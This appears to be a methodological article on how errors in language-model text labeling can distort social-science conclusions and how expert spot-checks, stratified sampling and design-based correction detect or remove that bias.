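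The team then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour manifestos. Slightly under half grouped the texts by information supplied with the dataset, such as an author's gender, and the rest by whether a text contained a keyword. For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran one regression with the reference labels and one with each set of model labels. In each regression they checked whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

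They distinguish four ways in which the model's labels can mislead:

- Type I error: the model's labels show a significant difference and the reference labels don't.
- Type II error: the reference labels show a significant difference and the model's labels don't.
- Type S error: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions (S stands for sign).
- Type M error: both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of a different size (M stands for magnitude).

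The overall risk of a wrong conclusion is the sum of the Type I, Type II and Type S error rates divided by two. This gives equal weight to hypotheses that are true according to the reference labels and those that are false. Type M errors are not included.

| Labels from | Wrong conclusions | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size (Type M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
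| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Random choice among the labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | not reported |

The smallest models did hardly better than random labeling, and the best were wrong on nearly a third of the hypotheses. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but GPT-4o found false differences as often as a model with 1 billion parameters.

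The row for random labels helps to explain why. Random labels shrink every difference toward zero, so they almost never create a significant one. GPT-4o's labels created a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the reference labels showed none. In some of these cases the reference result fell just short of significance, but Type I errors remained common when it was far from significant. Differential error would produce this pattern.

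Baumann and colleagues flipped some of the reference labels at random until their F1 score was as low as a model's. On several tasks, these random errors led to fewer wrong conclusions than the model's errors did.

Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was within 10% of the reference in only 2.7% of cases. A researcher may be able to use such labels to find out whether one party uses a frame more often than another, but probably not how much more often.

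### What predicted a wrong conclusion

The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and detailed framing categories. The Type I error rate reached nearly 70% when the reference labels gave a p-value close to 0.05. Errors also peaked when the p-value from the model's own labels was near 0.05, so a borderline result is a warning sign even for a researcher without reference labels.

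Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find which factors mattered most. The figures are shares of the variation that it explained.

| Factor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| F1 score | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.1% |
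| Detail of the prompt | 0.01% |

The whole regression explained only about 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. The F1 score therefore accounts for about 1% of the total. Prompt wording can still affect conclusions, despite the tiny figures for prompts. A better prompt raises the F1 score, so part of its effect appears in that row. The two prompt rows also compare types of prompt, such as brief and detailed ones, and rewording a prompt without changing its type can flip an individual result.

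### Choosing the result first

A different prompt or model can change a study's conclusion, so a researcher can keep trying them until one gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion that results from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. The term is modeled on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different statistical analyses until one is significant. LLM hacking happens earlier, when the data are being created, and a researcher can combine the two.

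The team counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gave a particular wrong answer.

| | All 18 models | Seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| A false difference can be made significant | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| A real difference can be hidden | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A real difference can be reversed | 68.3% | not reported here |

With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were 90 or more combinations to choose from, and on average each produced a false difference more than a quarter of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that at least one combination almost always produced a false difference, and a reader who saw only that combination would notice nothing odd. At least one combination also gave the right answer for 99.2% of the false hypotheses and 96.2% of the true ones.

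Honest researchers face the same choices without knowing which combinations give misleading results. Carlson and Burbano (2025), in *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research*, also found that changes in prompt design can significantly alter later analyses, and developed procedures for checking how sensitive a result is to such changes. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. This makes cherry-picking harder, but it won't reveal a bias that all the models share.

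### Re-analyses of published studies

That study tested the team's own hypotheses, whereas Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu reran the original analyses of the 14 political science articles they had re-labeled. The sign or significance of an estimate changed in 37% of cases, according to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a reader's notes on their paper. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean, and in some cases the estimate ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending only on the model.

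The 37% measures disagreement with the published results, some of which relied on labels from supervised models, so it is not an error rate. A shift from just significant to just insignificant also counts the same as a complete reversal. Still, the differences between models are hard to dismiss, because the models received identical texts and prompts and can't all be right.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits a 2019 article by Rozenas and Stukal on how autocratic governments manipulate economic news. The original study, which relied on crowd workers' labels, found that Russian news was more likely to attribute good economic news than bad to Russian officials. Eight language models labeled the whole archive again. The finding held with labels from some of them, including two open-weight models from OpenAI, but not with labels from several others. The attribution is often implicit, so a reader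 has to infer it. Notes on *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)* also record low agreement on tasks that require inference and high agreement where the evidence is explicit in the text.

The clearest reversal involves tweets by members of Congress that human coders labeled civil or uncivil. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera regressed the label on the member's party, chamber and gender. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. With labels from generative models, it was positive in all ten combinations of model and prompt, and statistically significant in eight. When Mistral was given labeled examples, its labels made the coefficient 23 percentage points too high, whereas the 95% confidence interval around the human-labeled estimate was only about 8 points wide.

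Errors equally common for both parties would have shrunk the gap but are very unlikely to have reversed it in all ten setups, so the models almost certainly erred differently on the two parties' tweets. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found party-related errors directly in the weakest setup, GPT-5.5-mini without examples, which mislabeled 48% of the tweets.

A careful researcher could easily have missed the reversal. Had they checked the finding with several models, as many guidelines advise, they would have found ten estimates with the same sign and taken them as confirmation. The mistake became visible only because people had labeled the tweets. Human labels for a random sample can reveal the same kind of problem and help correct the estimate.

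RoBERTa produced a coefficient close to the human benchmark, but it was trained on labels from the same coders, so it may have learned any bias they had.

The other two datasets in the study show milder effects. One regression related an article's year of publication to whether it conveyed a political threat. GPT-5.5 with labeled examples closely matched the human benchmark, Mistral and Llama overstated the trend, and GPT-5.5-mini with examples understated it. The other compared how many negative advertisements incumbents and challengers run. The best models came close to the human benchmark and the rest overstated the difference. No estimate changed sign in either dataset. Equal error rates can only make a difference smaller, so the overstated estimates are a sign that error rates varied with the year or with incumbency.

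### Cases where the finding survived

A study's main finding can hold even when a model's labeling errors are one-sided. The economist Scott Cunningham had GPT-4o mini re-label 304,995 segments of American political speech on immigration that a published study had classified with a trained RoBERTa model. The two classifiers agreed on 69% of segments, according to *Claude Code 15*, a summary of Cunningham's post. GPT-4o mini tended to choose "neutral" when it was uncertain, and it swapped positive and negative labels in only about 4% of cases. Both sets of labels showed the study's main finding, that Democrats and Republicans have diverged sharply since the 1970s.

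This is what the formula predicts if the model pulls both parties' speeches toward neutral at about the same rate. The gap shrinks, but a large one remains visible. The comparison is limited because both sets of labels came from machines. If RoBERTa and GPT-4o mini mislabeled one party's speeches in the same way, their labels would still show the same trend.

Results from experimental economics are also encouraging. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, used data from three published articles in which research assistants had coded participants' messages. Model coding met both reliability standards they set. High reliability limits how many errors can contribute to a one-sided bias.

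Human coders also have biases. Kotte cites research showing that coders' identities and beliefs affect which language they label as harmful. Kotte also cites a comparison that found models' biases on hate speech differ in structure from people's, across groups defined by social characteristics. Replacing people with a model may therefore replace one bias with another, and researchers can't assume that an error rate typical of human coding applies to the model.

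### Whether agreement with people protected the findings

In Baumann and colleagues' study, closer agreement with the reference labels only partly reduced the rate of wrong conclusions. When a model's F1 score was below 0.5, conclusions drawn from its labels were typically wrong more than 40% of the time. Within single tasks, the correlation between F1 and the rate of wrong conclusions ranged from −0.46, a clear benefit, to −0.02, practically none. On one essay-coding task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. On a task about the relevance of tweets, labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to the wrong conclusion for 16%.

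F1 pools the errors from all groups, so it can't show whether they fall mainly on one group. For example, GPT-5.5-mini with labeled examples performed best of the generative setups on the congressional tweets, but it reversed the sign of the party coefficient.

Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound conclusions either. Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement among the human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

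That last result is weaker than it sounds. To get clean reference labels, the team had removed every text on which annotators disagreed, which brought alpha to exactly 1 for most tasks where it was known. Only a handful of tasks had lower values, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The result does show that high agreement among people is not enough to ensure correct conclusions, because models often led to wrong ones on tasks where the remaining human labels agreed perfectly.

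Separate error tables for each group address the problem. If recall and the rate of false flags are similar across groups, the measured difference between the groups is probably real but smaller than the true difference. If these rates differ across groups, the size of the gap shows how much of the measured difference the model's errors could have produced.

### Replies to the re-analyses

All of the re-analyses count a departure from the reference labels as a mistake, but those labels may be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between models and people to ambiguity, and see little empirical reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. Baumann and colleagues partly address this objection by removing disputed texts, but more than a dozen of their 37 tasks had only one reference label per text, so disputed texts could not be identified. They acknowledge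 that the true risk may be higher or lower than they report, although the risk they estimated stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the reference estimates.

The objection is weaker against a reversed finding. If the human coders were too lenient toward Republicans in Congress and the models were right, the published comparison would be wrong instead of the new one. Either way, the two sets of labels support opposite conclusions, and a reader might accept either set. Nakamura and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule this out, because they measured how often models and people agree, not which way they lean when they disagree. The objection also doesn't change how easily a researcher can produce a chosen result, because that depends on differences between configurations, not on which one is correct.

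The overall rate of 31% needs more caution because it gives equal weight to true and false hypotheses and counts a shift from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051 as a wrong conclusion. The keyword hypotheses are also comparisons that a researcher might make, not published ones. The rate therefore does not show that a third of published findings based on model labels are false.

Some of the tested models were also weak by current standards. GPT-4o, the best in Baumann and colleagues' study, dates from 2024, and the models in Kotte's audit have 7 billion parameters. Newer models should miss fewer real differences, as larger ones did, but the gains slowed with size. In the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by about 14 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by 5. The rate of false differences hardly changed, and the reversed coefficients on the congressional tweets came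 from models as recent as GPT-5.5-mini.

Human coding gives analysts choices too. A team can rewrite its guidelines, which by itself can shift the labels substantially, or recruit coders who are likely to share its views. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticize an earlier study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, which found human coding more stable than most language models over several months, because it compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers. Nobody knows how much the human results would have varied across several pools.

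Baumann and colleagues concede that "annotator hacking" with human coders is possible in theory but think it is too expensive to be practical on a large scale. Ninety rounds of human coding, for example, would exceed almost any research budget. Cunningham's 304,995 labels from a language model cost $10.99. At that price, someone could label the whole archive 90 times, with a different prompt each time, for about $1,000 and publish the version that gave the preferred answer.

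## What expert spot-checks can and cannot detect

A language model can relabel an archive for a few dollars, but experts have to read texts one at a time, so most researchers ask them to check only a sample of the model's labels. How much this spot-check reveals depends on how many texts the experts check, which texts the researcher picks, and whether the experts can see the model's labels.

### What a random sample estimates

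When experts label a random sample of the archive, the share of those texts that the model got wrong estimates its error rate on the whole archive. If they find 10 errors in 200 texts, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The size of the archive hardly affects this interval, so a sample of 200 gives nearly the same precision for 2 million articles as for 20,000.

To plan a check, a researcher can work backward from the margin of error:

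margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the expected accuracy and n is the number of texts. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this formula to plan a check of Llama 3.3 70B, which had extracted the values of several variables from narratives that other models had written. For a margin of 5 points at an accuracy of 90%, the formula gives 139 texts. Llama's answers matched a human reader's in 96.4% of the cases that the reader could decide. But the texts came from about ten models, so each model contributed only about 14, which gives a margin of about 16 points per model. The check supports a claim about Llama's average accuracy, but it can't show whether Llama read some models' narratives less accurately than others, which matters because the study also compared the models with one another.

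The formula fails when the experts find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random texts contain no errors is (1 − e)^n, which drops to 5% when e is about 3/n. So after n checks without an error, an error rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible, which is known as the rule of three. If the model labeled all 300 texts in a sample correctly, its error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 wrong labels in an archive of 100,000.

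Those 1,000 errors could be all the texts that matter. If 1,000 of the 100,000 articles describe protests, a model that never assigns the label "protest" is wrong on only 1% of the archive. It has about a 5% chance of passing a check of 300 random texts without an error, and a 37% chance of passing a check of 100.

### Rare categories and unseen misses

At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 200 texts contains only about two protests, and 13% of such samples contain none. Suppose the sample has two protests and the model finds half of all protests. It will find both in a quarter of such samples and neither in another quarter, so the researcher could easily conclude that recall is perfect or zero. To estimate a recall of 0.80 to within 10 points, the experts need to see about 62 protests, which means reading about 6,200 random texts.

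Social media platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" here should mean precision and recall, because literal accuracy is unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other. They cite Facebook's reporting of prevalence, with 2 in 1,000 posts containing hate speech as an example. At that prevalence, estimating recall with the same margin would take about 31,000 posts.

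Checking only the articles that a model labeled as protests, which are few and easy to find, measures the model's precision but not its recall. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 articles report protests. One model labels 500 articles as protests, 450 of them correctly, and another labels 1,000, 900 of them correctly. Experts who check a random 100 of the flagged articles from each model will find about 90 correct. But the first model has missed 550 of the protest articles, and the second has missed only 100.

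To estimate recall, the experts also have to check a sample of unflagged texts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which deals with document searches, estimates the number of relevant texts in each part of the archive:

recall = relevant texts among the flagged / (relevant among the flagged + relevant among the unflagged)

For the cautious model, the experts might find 90 protests among 100 flagged articles and three among 500 unflagged ones. Scaled up, that is 450 protests among the 500 flagged articles and 597 among the other 99,500, which gives an estimated recall of 0.43, close to the true 0.45. If the experts had happened to find one missed protest instead of three, the estimate would have been 0.69, and with five it would have been 0.31. King and Lowe's correction for rare event types is uncertain for the same reason.

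### Two outlets and a false gap

A spot-check can also miss errors in a common category if they affect only one of the groups being compared, such as one of two news outlets in a study of how often each reports on protests.

| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Articles about protests | 500 | 500 |
| Protest articles the model finds | 500 | 500 |
| Other articles it wrongly flags | 0 | 270 (6%) |
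| True share of protest articles | 10% | 10% |
| Measured share | 10% | 15.4% |

The model labels about 97.3% of the 10,000 articles correctly, and its alpha with the experts is about 0.87, above Krippendorff's stricter cut-off of 0.80. Yet its labels show a gap of 5.4 percentage points between two outlets that do not differ. The gap is about eight standard errors from zero, so a reader would be confident that the outlets differ.

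A check of 100 random articles would find about three errors, and the researcher would report an accuracy of 97%. Even if all three errors came from Outlet B, they would be weak evidence of a difference between outlets. With 50 articles from each outlet, the difference is significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, only if one outlet has at least six errors when the other has none. The model's error rate on Outlet B is 5.4%, so a sample of 50 articles would contain six or more errors only about 5% of the time. With 150 articles from each outlet, six errors are still enough, and the chance of finding at least that many rises to about 80%.

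In a simulated drug trial in *Benchmark Illusion*, more accurate labels of patients' side effects led to a worse estimate of the drug's effect than less accurate labels did. The drug's true effect in the regression is 1.0. Labels with random errors give an estimate of about 0.62, while labels that are more accurate overall but miss side effects among treated patients give 0.37.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found a similar problem in real data. Six language models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic scorer flagged answers for unsupported claims. In a check of 288 answers, 48 per condition, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 harmless answers in one condition (2.6%) and 7 of 21 in another (33.3%). Even that difference was not significant after correction for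 multiple comparisons. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 292 harmless answers per condition.

A second check was more sensitive because it followed the same 300 cases through different follow-up prompts. In the scorer's labels, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt that expressed confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. The difference was only 2.3 points in the reference labels, too small to distinguish from zero, but those labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, and not from experts. A third model's labels also showed a 2.3-point difference, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error was the scorer's.

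The sample size needed to detect a one-sided error depends on how consistent the error is. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) measured how many essays were needed to distinguish a model's average over- or under-grading from zero. A few essays were enough in some setups, but the whole dataset was too small in others. The procedure added five essays at a time and stopped as soon as the confidence interval excluded zero. Checking repeatedly makes a chance result more likely, so the smallest of these sample sizes are probably too low.

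Small checks are still a good way to rule out models that score poorly. Baumann and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on samples of 100 or 1,000 human labels led to fewer wrong conclusions. But a good score does not establish that a model's errors are the same in each group.

### Choosing which texts to check

A researcher who knows what the study will compare can choose the sample to suit that comparison. Fang and colleagues advise stratifying the expert-labeled texts by subgroup, such as period or source, by drawing a set number from each. In the two-outlet study, the researcher would draw 150 articles from each outlet and report each outlet's errors separately.

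Stratifying by the model's label as well can greatly reduce the number of articles the experts need to check. The model flagged 770 articles from Outlet B, and 270 of them (35%) are not about protests. If the experts check 20 flagged articles from each outlet, 40 in total instead of 300, they have almost a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. This works because all the errors in the example are false flags. If the model had missed protests in Outlet B instead, these 40 articles would have shown no errors, so the researcher also needs a sample of unflagged articles.

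A stratified sample has a different make-up from the archive, so the researcher has to weight the results. Suppose the experts check 200 of the 1,270 flagged articles and 200 of the 8,730 unflagged ones, and find 43 errors, all among the flagged. The unweighted error rate is 43 out of 400, or almost 11%. But each flagged article in the sample represents 6.35 articles in the archive, and each unflagged one represents 43.65. The 43 errors therefore represent about 273 in the archive, an error rate of 2.7%.

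Disagreement between models can help experts find missed protests, which are rare among the unflagged texts. Suppose a less selective model flags 2,000 of the 99,500 articles that the cautious model did not flag, including 440 of the 550 missed protests. If the experts check 500 unflagged articles at random, the estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 330. If they instead check 100 of the 2,000 disputed articles and 400 of the rest, and the researcher weights the results, the standard error falls to about 180. A simple random sample would have to be more than three times as large to be as precise.

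Wei and colleagues use a trained classifier's scores in the same way. They sort posts into bins by score, sample within each bin and weight the results. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also varies each text's chance of selection within a stratum. A text that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. Ideally, researchers would sample only the texts that the model got wrong, but they don't know which those are in advance, so they rely on a score that predicts errors. The strata limit the damage if that score is poor.

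He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measure disagreement among several models with a score called vote entropy:

disagreement = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n)

Here p is the share of the n models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each gives a different label. With six models, it is 0.25 if one dissents and 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels. He and colleagues used the score to choose tutoring-session excerpts on which the models disagreed strongly. Experts labeled these excerpts and explained their choices, and a language model revised the codebook accordingly. With the revised codebook, models matched expert labels on 64.9% of the test texts, compared with 57.8% with a codebook that experts had developed over six months.

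A sample of disputed texts helps improve a codebook, but it gives a misleading error rate unless it is weighted. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on a sample with many difficult answers. A sample can also be too easy, as in Haman's benchmark, which includes only posts on which three models agreed.

The experts also have to check texts on which the models agree, even though errors there are rare. In the example with the less selective model, 110 missed protests are among the 97,500 articles that neither model flagged. If the experts check 400 of these articles, they will find none of the 110 almost two times in three. By the rule of three, finding no errors in those 400 articles is consistent with up to about 730 missed protests, which is more than the cautious model actually missed in total.

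### When to draw a new sample

Researchers often use expert labels both to improve the prompt and to evaluate it. If they try several versions and keep the one with the highest score, they partly select for luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each label 85% of the archive correctly. On a sample of 100 texts, the best of them would score about 91% on average if their errors were independent, and somewhat less if their errors were correlated. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend searching for a prompt on one set of texts and evaluating the best one on another set that appears in neither the prompt's examples nor any training data.

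A spot-check's result applies only to the model, prompt and texts it covered. Crayton treats a change in any of them, or in the label definitions, as a new validation problem. If only the model changes, the researcher can have the new model label the same texts and compare its labels with the experts' existing ones, provided those did not guide the choice of the new model. If the archive grows to include another newspaper or a later period, the experts have to label new texts. Because companies can alter a model without notice, a long project should repeat the check at intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.

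### Reviewers who see the model's label first

Experts who are shown the model's label and asked whether it is right may overlook some of its errors, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. This kind of check seems efficient, but it can make the model look more accurate than it is.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this drift in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers matched 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines to 20 themes, with five people for each quote. Some saw only the quote, and others also saw GPT-4's suggestions. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, ran a smaller test in which four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one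 interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them.

| Study | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4's labels that most of the five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4's average F1, with people's majority labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues | Kappa between the experts and GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

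GPT-4's labels were identical in both conditions of the crowd experiment, so its higher F1 came entirely from the change in people's labels. People moved toward whichever model's suggestions they saw. Llama 3.1's F1 also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions, although the two models' labels matched each other only moderately (F1 of 0.62). This makes it less likely that the suggestions improved the labels just by reminding people of themes they had overlooked. The shift also changed the substantive results, with the theme "basing decisions on data" going from 4 quotes to 19. The suggestions didn't save time. People took about 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

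All four of Choi and colleagues' experts agreed more with the model when they saw its labels, with kappa increasing by 0.03 to 0.55, though crowd workers may be easier to influence. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only four experts and four interviews, and each expert labeled a different interview in each condition. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, so they may have read the text less closely.

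Reviewers overlook some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Reviewers caught 82% of the planted errors that changed digits and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions. The rule-breaking errors are the most similar to a misapplied codebook. If a model breaks a codebook rule in 10% of texts and reviewers catch 31% of these errors, they will report a rate of about 3%. All the reviewers saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to anchoring and how much to the difficulty of the rules. However, reviewers overlooked more errors if they had a favorable view of AI or had to supply the correct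 figure whenever they rejected a suggestion.

People do not always accept a model's mistakes so readily. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions corrected many of the wrong ones and labeled more accurately than students who worked without suggestions. Suggestions can therefore be a good way to produce labels, but a spot-check is meant to measure the model's errors, and even a slight drift toward the suggested labels biases that measurement in the model's favor.

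Developers have tried to design review forms that reduce the drift. The review tool in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows the model's label but makes reviewers choose from the full list of labels instead of clicking to approve. This removes the easiest shortcut but probably not the anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also had to choose every label themselves when the suggestions appeared as text, and they still followed GPT-4 closely. For the same reason, researchers should be wary of saving time by having a strong model draft the reference labels and a person verify them, an option Fang and colleagues mention.

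Blind coding keeps the model's labels from influencing the experts. They label the texts from the codebook alone, and the researcher then compares their labels with the model's. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, two people coded the same 100 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. On a separate random sample of 350 papers, the kappa between human and model labels was 0.72, which the researchers regard as good enough for studying how common each category is. Comparing the human and model totals for each category would have been better evidence for that purpose, because kappa doesn't show whether the model assigns a category too often or too rarely.

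When blind labels and model labels differ, the person who decides which is right can also work blind. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five language models applied a 72-item codebook to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. An independent expert then compared pairs of label sets for the same message, in random order and without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert could prefer one set, accept both or reject both. When comparing a human set with a model set, the expert preferred the human's in 265 cases and the model's in 250.

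### Errors that no sample size reveals

More checks narrow the margin of error around the experts' answer, but that answer can still be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study, the three trained people agreed fairly well on when a message concerned skills in English language arts. But when only one of two label sets included this item, the independent expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had assigned it and 30% of the time if a person had. The expert judged that all three people had applied the item too narrowly. If they had done the spot-check, they would have counted many of the models' better labels as errors, however many messages they read. The study had only one independent expert, though, and another might have sided with the people. A typical item also had only 18 disputed cases.

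A change of experts can also change a study's conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as scored against the labels in the public archive that supplied the images. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels, and considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's labels, which was not a statistically significant change. The developers had trained the assistant on labels from the public archive, so a student who copied one of its mistakes could get credit for a correct answer. The panel's labels weren't clearly better, since its members had a kappa of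 only 0.38 on whether an image showed arthritis. When experts agree this poorly, checking more texts won't make their labels a better reference, so the first step is to find out why they disagree.

Spot-checks can also miss a flaw in the codebook, however many labels the experts check, because they follow the same incomplete rules as the model. This happened in Halterman and Keith's simulations. To find the flaw, researchers have to compare the labels with a source that doesn't depend on the codebook, such as police records of demonstrations, or have specialists read the labeled texts and judge whether each one describes what the study means by a protest.

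A spot-check also cannot detect texts that never entered the archive. Suppose a researcher builds an archive by searching newspaper databases for the word "protest". Reports that mention only a "march" or a "sit-in" will be missing, and if one newspaper prefers those words, it will seem to report fewer protests than the others. Experts could check every article in the archive and find no errors. To discover the missing reports, the researcher would have to read some complete issues of each newspaper.

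## Correcting estimates with a sample of expert labels

If experts spot-check a model's labels and find too many errors, the researcher can rewrite the prompt, switch models or give up on the labels. But Baumann and colleagues showed that accuracy alone doesn't protect a finding from the model's errors. The researcher can also use the expert labels to calculate how far those errors have moved an estimate, and subtract that amount.

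### The correction formula

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. Experts label a random sample of the archive, and the researcher calculates a corrected label for every text. In its simplest form:

corrected label = model label + (sampled / sampling probability) × (expert label − model label)

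A label is 1 for a protest and 0 otherwise, and "sampled" is 1 if an expert labeled the text and 0 if not. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. The researcher then calculates the share or fits the regression with the corrected labels.

Suppose the experts label 1 article in 20, a sampling probability of 0.05. If the model wrongly flagged one of these articles, its corrected label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. For each such article, there are on average 19 other wrongly flagged articles that the experts didn't label, each with a label of 1. The −19 is meaningless as a label for one article, but it cancels those 19 labels when all the labels are added up.

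The errors cancel whatever their pattern. Take any text with model label m, expert label e and sampling probability π. Its corrected label is m + (e − m)/π if it enters the sample and m if it doesn't, so the average over all possible samples is

π × [m + (e − m)/π] + (1 − π) × m = e

Because the model's label cancels out, the corrected labels add up, on average, to the total the experts would have reached by labeling the whole archive, even if the model's errors all fall on one party or one decade. The method is called design-based because the proof depends only on how the researcher drew the sample.

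In the two-outlet archive, the model's labels showed a gap of 5.4 percentage points between outlets with equal shares of protest articles. Suppose the experts label 250 of the 5,000 articles from each outlet, so that each labeled article represents 20. Outlet A has no errors to correct. Outlet B has 270 wrongly flagged articles, and its sample will contain 13.5 of them on average. If it contains 13, the model's count of 770 protests is corrected to 770 − 13 × 20 = 510, or 10.2%. If it contains 14, the corrected count is 490, or 9.8%.

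Over repeated samples, the corrected gap is centered on zero, with a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points. The 500 expert labels alone would give ±5.3 points, and it would take about 880 expert labels per outlet to match the corrected estimate's precision. The corrected interval includes only the uncertainty from sampling articles for the experts. It also assigns no uncertainty to Outlet A, because its sample of 250 contained no errors, although its true error rate could still be about 1%.

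### Drawing the sample

The researcher must know each text's probability of being selected for expert labeling, and no text may have a probability of zero. If the experts check only flagged articles, for example, the correction removes false flags but can't restore missed protests. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that the correction also fails if a researcher hand-codes the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest texts for convenience, because the other texts' chances of selection are then unknown.

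The sampling probabilities can differ between articles. The experts could check 125 of Outlet B's 770 flagged articles and 125 of its 4,230 unflagged ones, with sampling probabilities of 0.16 and 0.03. All of the model's errors are among the flagged articles, so the interval narrows to about ±1.3 points with no extra labeling. This design is riskier if the model misses protests. Each unflagged article in the sample represents 34 articles, so finding one missed protest would raise Outlet B's estimated share by 0.7 points.

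This problem is severe for rare categories. In the archive of 100,000 articles, a cautious model labeled 500 as protests and missed 550 of the 1,000 real ones. If experts label 500 articles chosen at random, each missed protest they find adds 200 to the total. The corrected total is unbiased, averaging 1,000 over repeated samples, but it varies too much to be usable. About 6% of samples contain no missed protests, which leaves the total at 500 or lower.

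Egami and colleagues also assume that the whole archive is available when the experts start labeling. If the researcher then adds a later period or another newspaper, the new texts had no chance of being sampled for expert labeling, and a correction based on the old sample may not fit them.

### Related methods

Egami and colleagues replace the raw model label in the formula with a prediction of the expert label. They get this prediction from a small statistical model trained on the expert-labeled texts, with the language model's label and other information, such as the outlet, as inputs. In Outlet B, 65% of flagged articles are protests, so a flagged article would enter the formula as about 0.65 instead of 1. With good predictions, the interval in the random-sample example shrinks from ±2.8 to about ±2.3 points. To keep the errors independent, the researcher splits the texts into groups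 and predicts each group with a model trained on the others, a procedure called cross-fitting.

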